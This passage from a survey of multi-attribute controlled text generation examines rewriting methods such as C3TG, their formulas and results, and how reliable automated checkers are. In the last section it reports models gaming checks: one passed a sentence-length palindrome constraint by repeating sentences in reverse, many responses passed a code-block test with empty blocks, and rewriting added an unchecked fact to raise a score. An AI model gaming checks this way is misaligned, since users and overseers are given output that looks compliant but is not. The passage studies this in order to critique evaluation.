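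Baheti and colleagues compared three ways to use five rewriting attempts: rewriting the original each time and keeping the best result, rewriting each result in turn, and continuing only from rewrites that improved the reward. The table shows how often the text reached both target ranges, in percent.

| Method | Five separate rewrites | Each from the last | Only from improvements |
|---|---|---|---|
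| Llama 3 8B with ten examples | 59.4 | – | – |
| Editor with control codes | 82.8 | 80.9 | 82.8 |
| Editor with scores and target ranges | 82.0 | 81.5 | 83.5 |
| The same, also shown the original review | 83.5 | 84.0 | 85.5 |

Starting each rewrite from an improved version was only two points better than making five separate attempts. It helped most with the extreme combinations, which were hardest to reach. Showing the editor the original review also helped, because successive rewrites otherwise drift from the review's content. Most of the advantage over Llama 3 came from training the editor, which required about 250,000 synthetic variations and 300,000 training steps for just two attributes.

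### Blending first, then rewriting

*C3TG*, published by Li, Yang and colleagues in November 2025, describes a system that covers 17 attributes of emotion, style, tone and topic, and also reduces toxicity. Users request some of these at chosen strengths, such as joy at 0.8 and humour at 0.6. The system has two phases, and only the second can work without access to a model's probabilities.

The first phase combines versions of Llama 2 that the researchers fine-tuned for different attributes. If Qᵢ is the next-token distribution of version i and λᵢ is its weight, C3TG looks for the distribution P with the smallest weighted sum of Kullback–Leibler divergences from all of them. The solution is a weighted geometric mean:

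P(token) ∝ Q₁(token)^(λ₁/Λ) × … × Qₙ(token)^(λₙ/Λ), where Λ = λ₁ + … + λₙ

Only the ratios between the weights matter. Requests for joy and humour at 0.9 each give the same distribution as requests at 0.1 each, so this phase alone cannot set the degree of both attributes. That depends on the second phase, where one classifier C per attribute scores the text x and the program calculates an energy:

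E(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ × |Cᵢ(x) − Tᵢ| + Σⱼ βⱼ × |Cⱼ(x) − Cⱼ(previous text)|

The first sum measures the distance from the targets T. The second penalises changes to attributes that the current rewrite is not supposed to adjust, with larger penalties for attributes that tend to vary with the one being adjusted. Suppose one rewrite brings joy to its target but makes the text 0.5 less polite, while another leaves joy 0.1 short and changes nothing else. With α at 1 and β at 0.3, their energies are 0.15 and 0.10, so the second rewrite is preferred.

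A separate Llama 2 model turns the scores into instructions for rewriting. It starts with the attributes furthest from their targets, then balances the others, and finally makes small adjustments. C3TG accepts a rewrite only if it lowers the energy. Finding one takes about four attempts per round, and C3TG usually runs for about three rounds.

The table compares it with a plain instruction and with Model Arithmetic, which combines next-token probabilities without rewriting. Accuracy is the percentage of requested attributes that classifiers found in short everyday stories and in longer fiction. The last two columns come from a test that requested fear at 0.7 and joy at 1.0 in the same story.

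| Method | Short stories | Longer fiction | Average distance from targets | Average change in other attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Arithmetic | 87.5 | 84.2 | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| Plain instruction | 89.5 | 80.0 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| C3TG | 90.4 | 85.6 | 0.08 | 0.16 |

C3TG was barely more accurate than a plain instruction on short stories, but clearly better on longer fiction and at balancing fear and joy. Its success with fear and joy suggests that the two are compatible at those levels, although Li and colleagues call them a conflict. The comparison favours C3TG because the plain instruction had only one attempt. Comparing C3TG with the best of a dozen ordinary rewrites would have been fairer.

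Tests of partial versions of C3TG raise more doubts about its design. On short stories, accuracy was 65.2% after the first phase alone, 74.2% after one round of rewriting and 85.6% after two. C3TG therefore needed a third round to exceed the plain instruction's accuracy. Removing the penalty for side effects lowered accuracy to 78.5%, so the penalty does seem useful. The researchers did not try starting from text generated from the plain instruction, which might have made most of the rewriting unnecessary.

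Li and colleagues report that C3TG takes 1.6 times as long as the fastest method they compared it with, but they don't name that method. If it was the plain instruction, the figure is hard to reconcile with about a dozen rewriting attempts per text.

### When the checker is wrong

Retries and rewriting both need a checker for every attribute, and it has to be more reliable than the model's own writing. Let p again be the joint accuracy of one try, s the share of correct texts that the checker accepts, and c the share of faulty texts that it rejects. If the program keeps trying until the checker accepts a text, the probability that this text is correct is:

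p × s / [p × s + (1 − p) × (1 − c)]

Suppose the checker accepts every correct text and rejects 95% of faulty ones. If p is 50%, then 95% of accepted texts are correct. If p is 5.7%, only 55% of them are. Allowing more tries does not raise these percentages, because the program stops at the first text that passes. Accepted texts are therefore least reliable when joint accuracy is low, which is also when users most need retries.

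Judge models can be much worse than this. In Harada and colleagues' test with ten instructions, GPT-4o accepted about three times as many texts as followed all ten, so at most about a third of the accepted texts were correct. Using one model as both writer and judge adds another risk, since *MMMT-IF* reports that judge models favour their own answers.

Rewriting can make these errors worse because it searches for texts that score well. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, C3TG rewrites a story about a cat that was sick on a bed cover, with a target score of 0.6 for "knowledge". The first rewrite adds that most cats recover from an upset stomach in about twenty minutes. The second changes this to half an hour, and the third changes it back. The knowledge score rises from 0.10 to 0.58, although nothing in the process checks whether the claim is true. The final version also omits the narrator's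 disability, which was important to the original story.

Programs can also accept texts that miss the point of a request. Vasileva found that 82% of the responses that passed a test for code blocks contained empty ones. Another constraint required sentence lengths to form a palindrome, so that the first sentence had as many words as the last, and so on. Llama 3.1 405B passed once by repeating its first three sentences in reverse order at the end. Claude 4.7 Opus wrote seven different sentences for the same prompt and failed because two pairs differed in length by one word. A program that kept only passing texts would keep the repetitive one.

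A checker that rejects good texts wastes attempts and can steer rewriting away from a correct answer. In a sample that Vasileva audited, about 27% of the failures on a constraint requiring items in a given order were correct answers in a list format that the checker could not read.

Adding a new attribute to a rewriting system is easy if a rough checker is acceptable. Li and colleagues adapted an existing classifier to satire in 25 seconds, using about 500 examples that a language model had written from a definition, and report an accuracy of 91.8%. But a classifier trained this way learns to detect the kind of text the language model produces as satire, which may differ from what readers consider satirical.

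Scores from the checker that guided the rewriting therefore need confirmation from another source. Baheti and colleagues used the same scorers to choose rewrites and to measure success. Li and colleagues also had five people rate how well the texts matched the requested attributes. On short stories, C3TG scored 4.74 out of 5 and the plain instruction scored 4.73. On longer fiction, C3TG scored 3.65 and the plain instruction scored 3.24, but an ordinary fine-tuned model also scored 3.65 without any rewriting.
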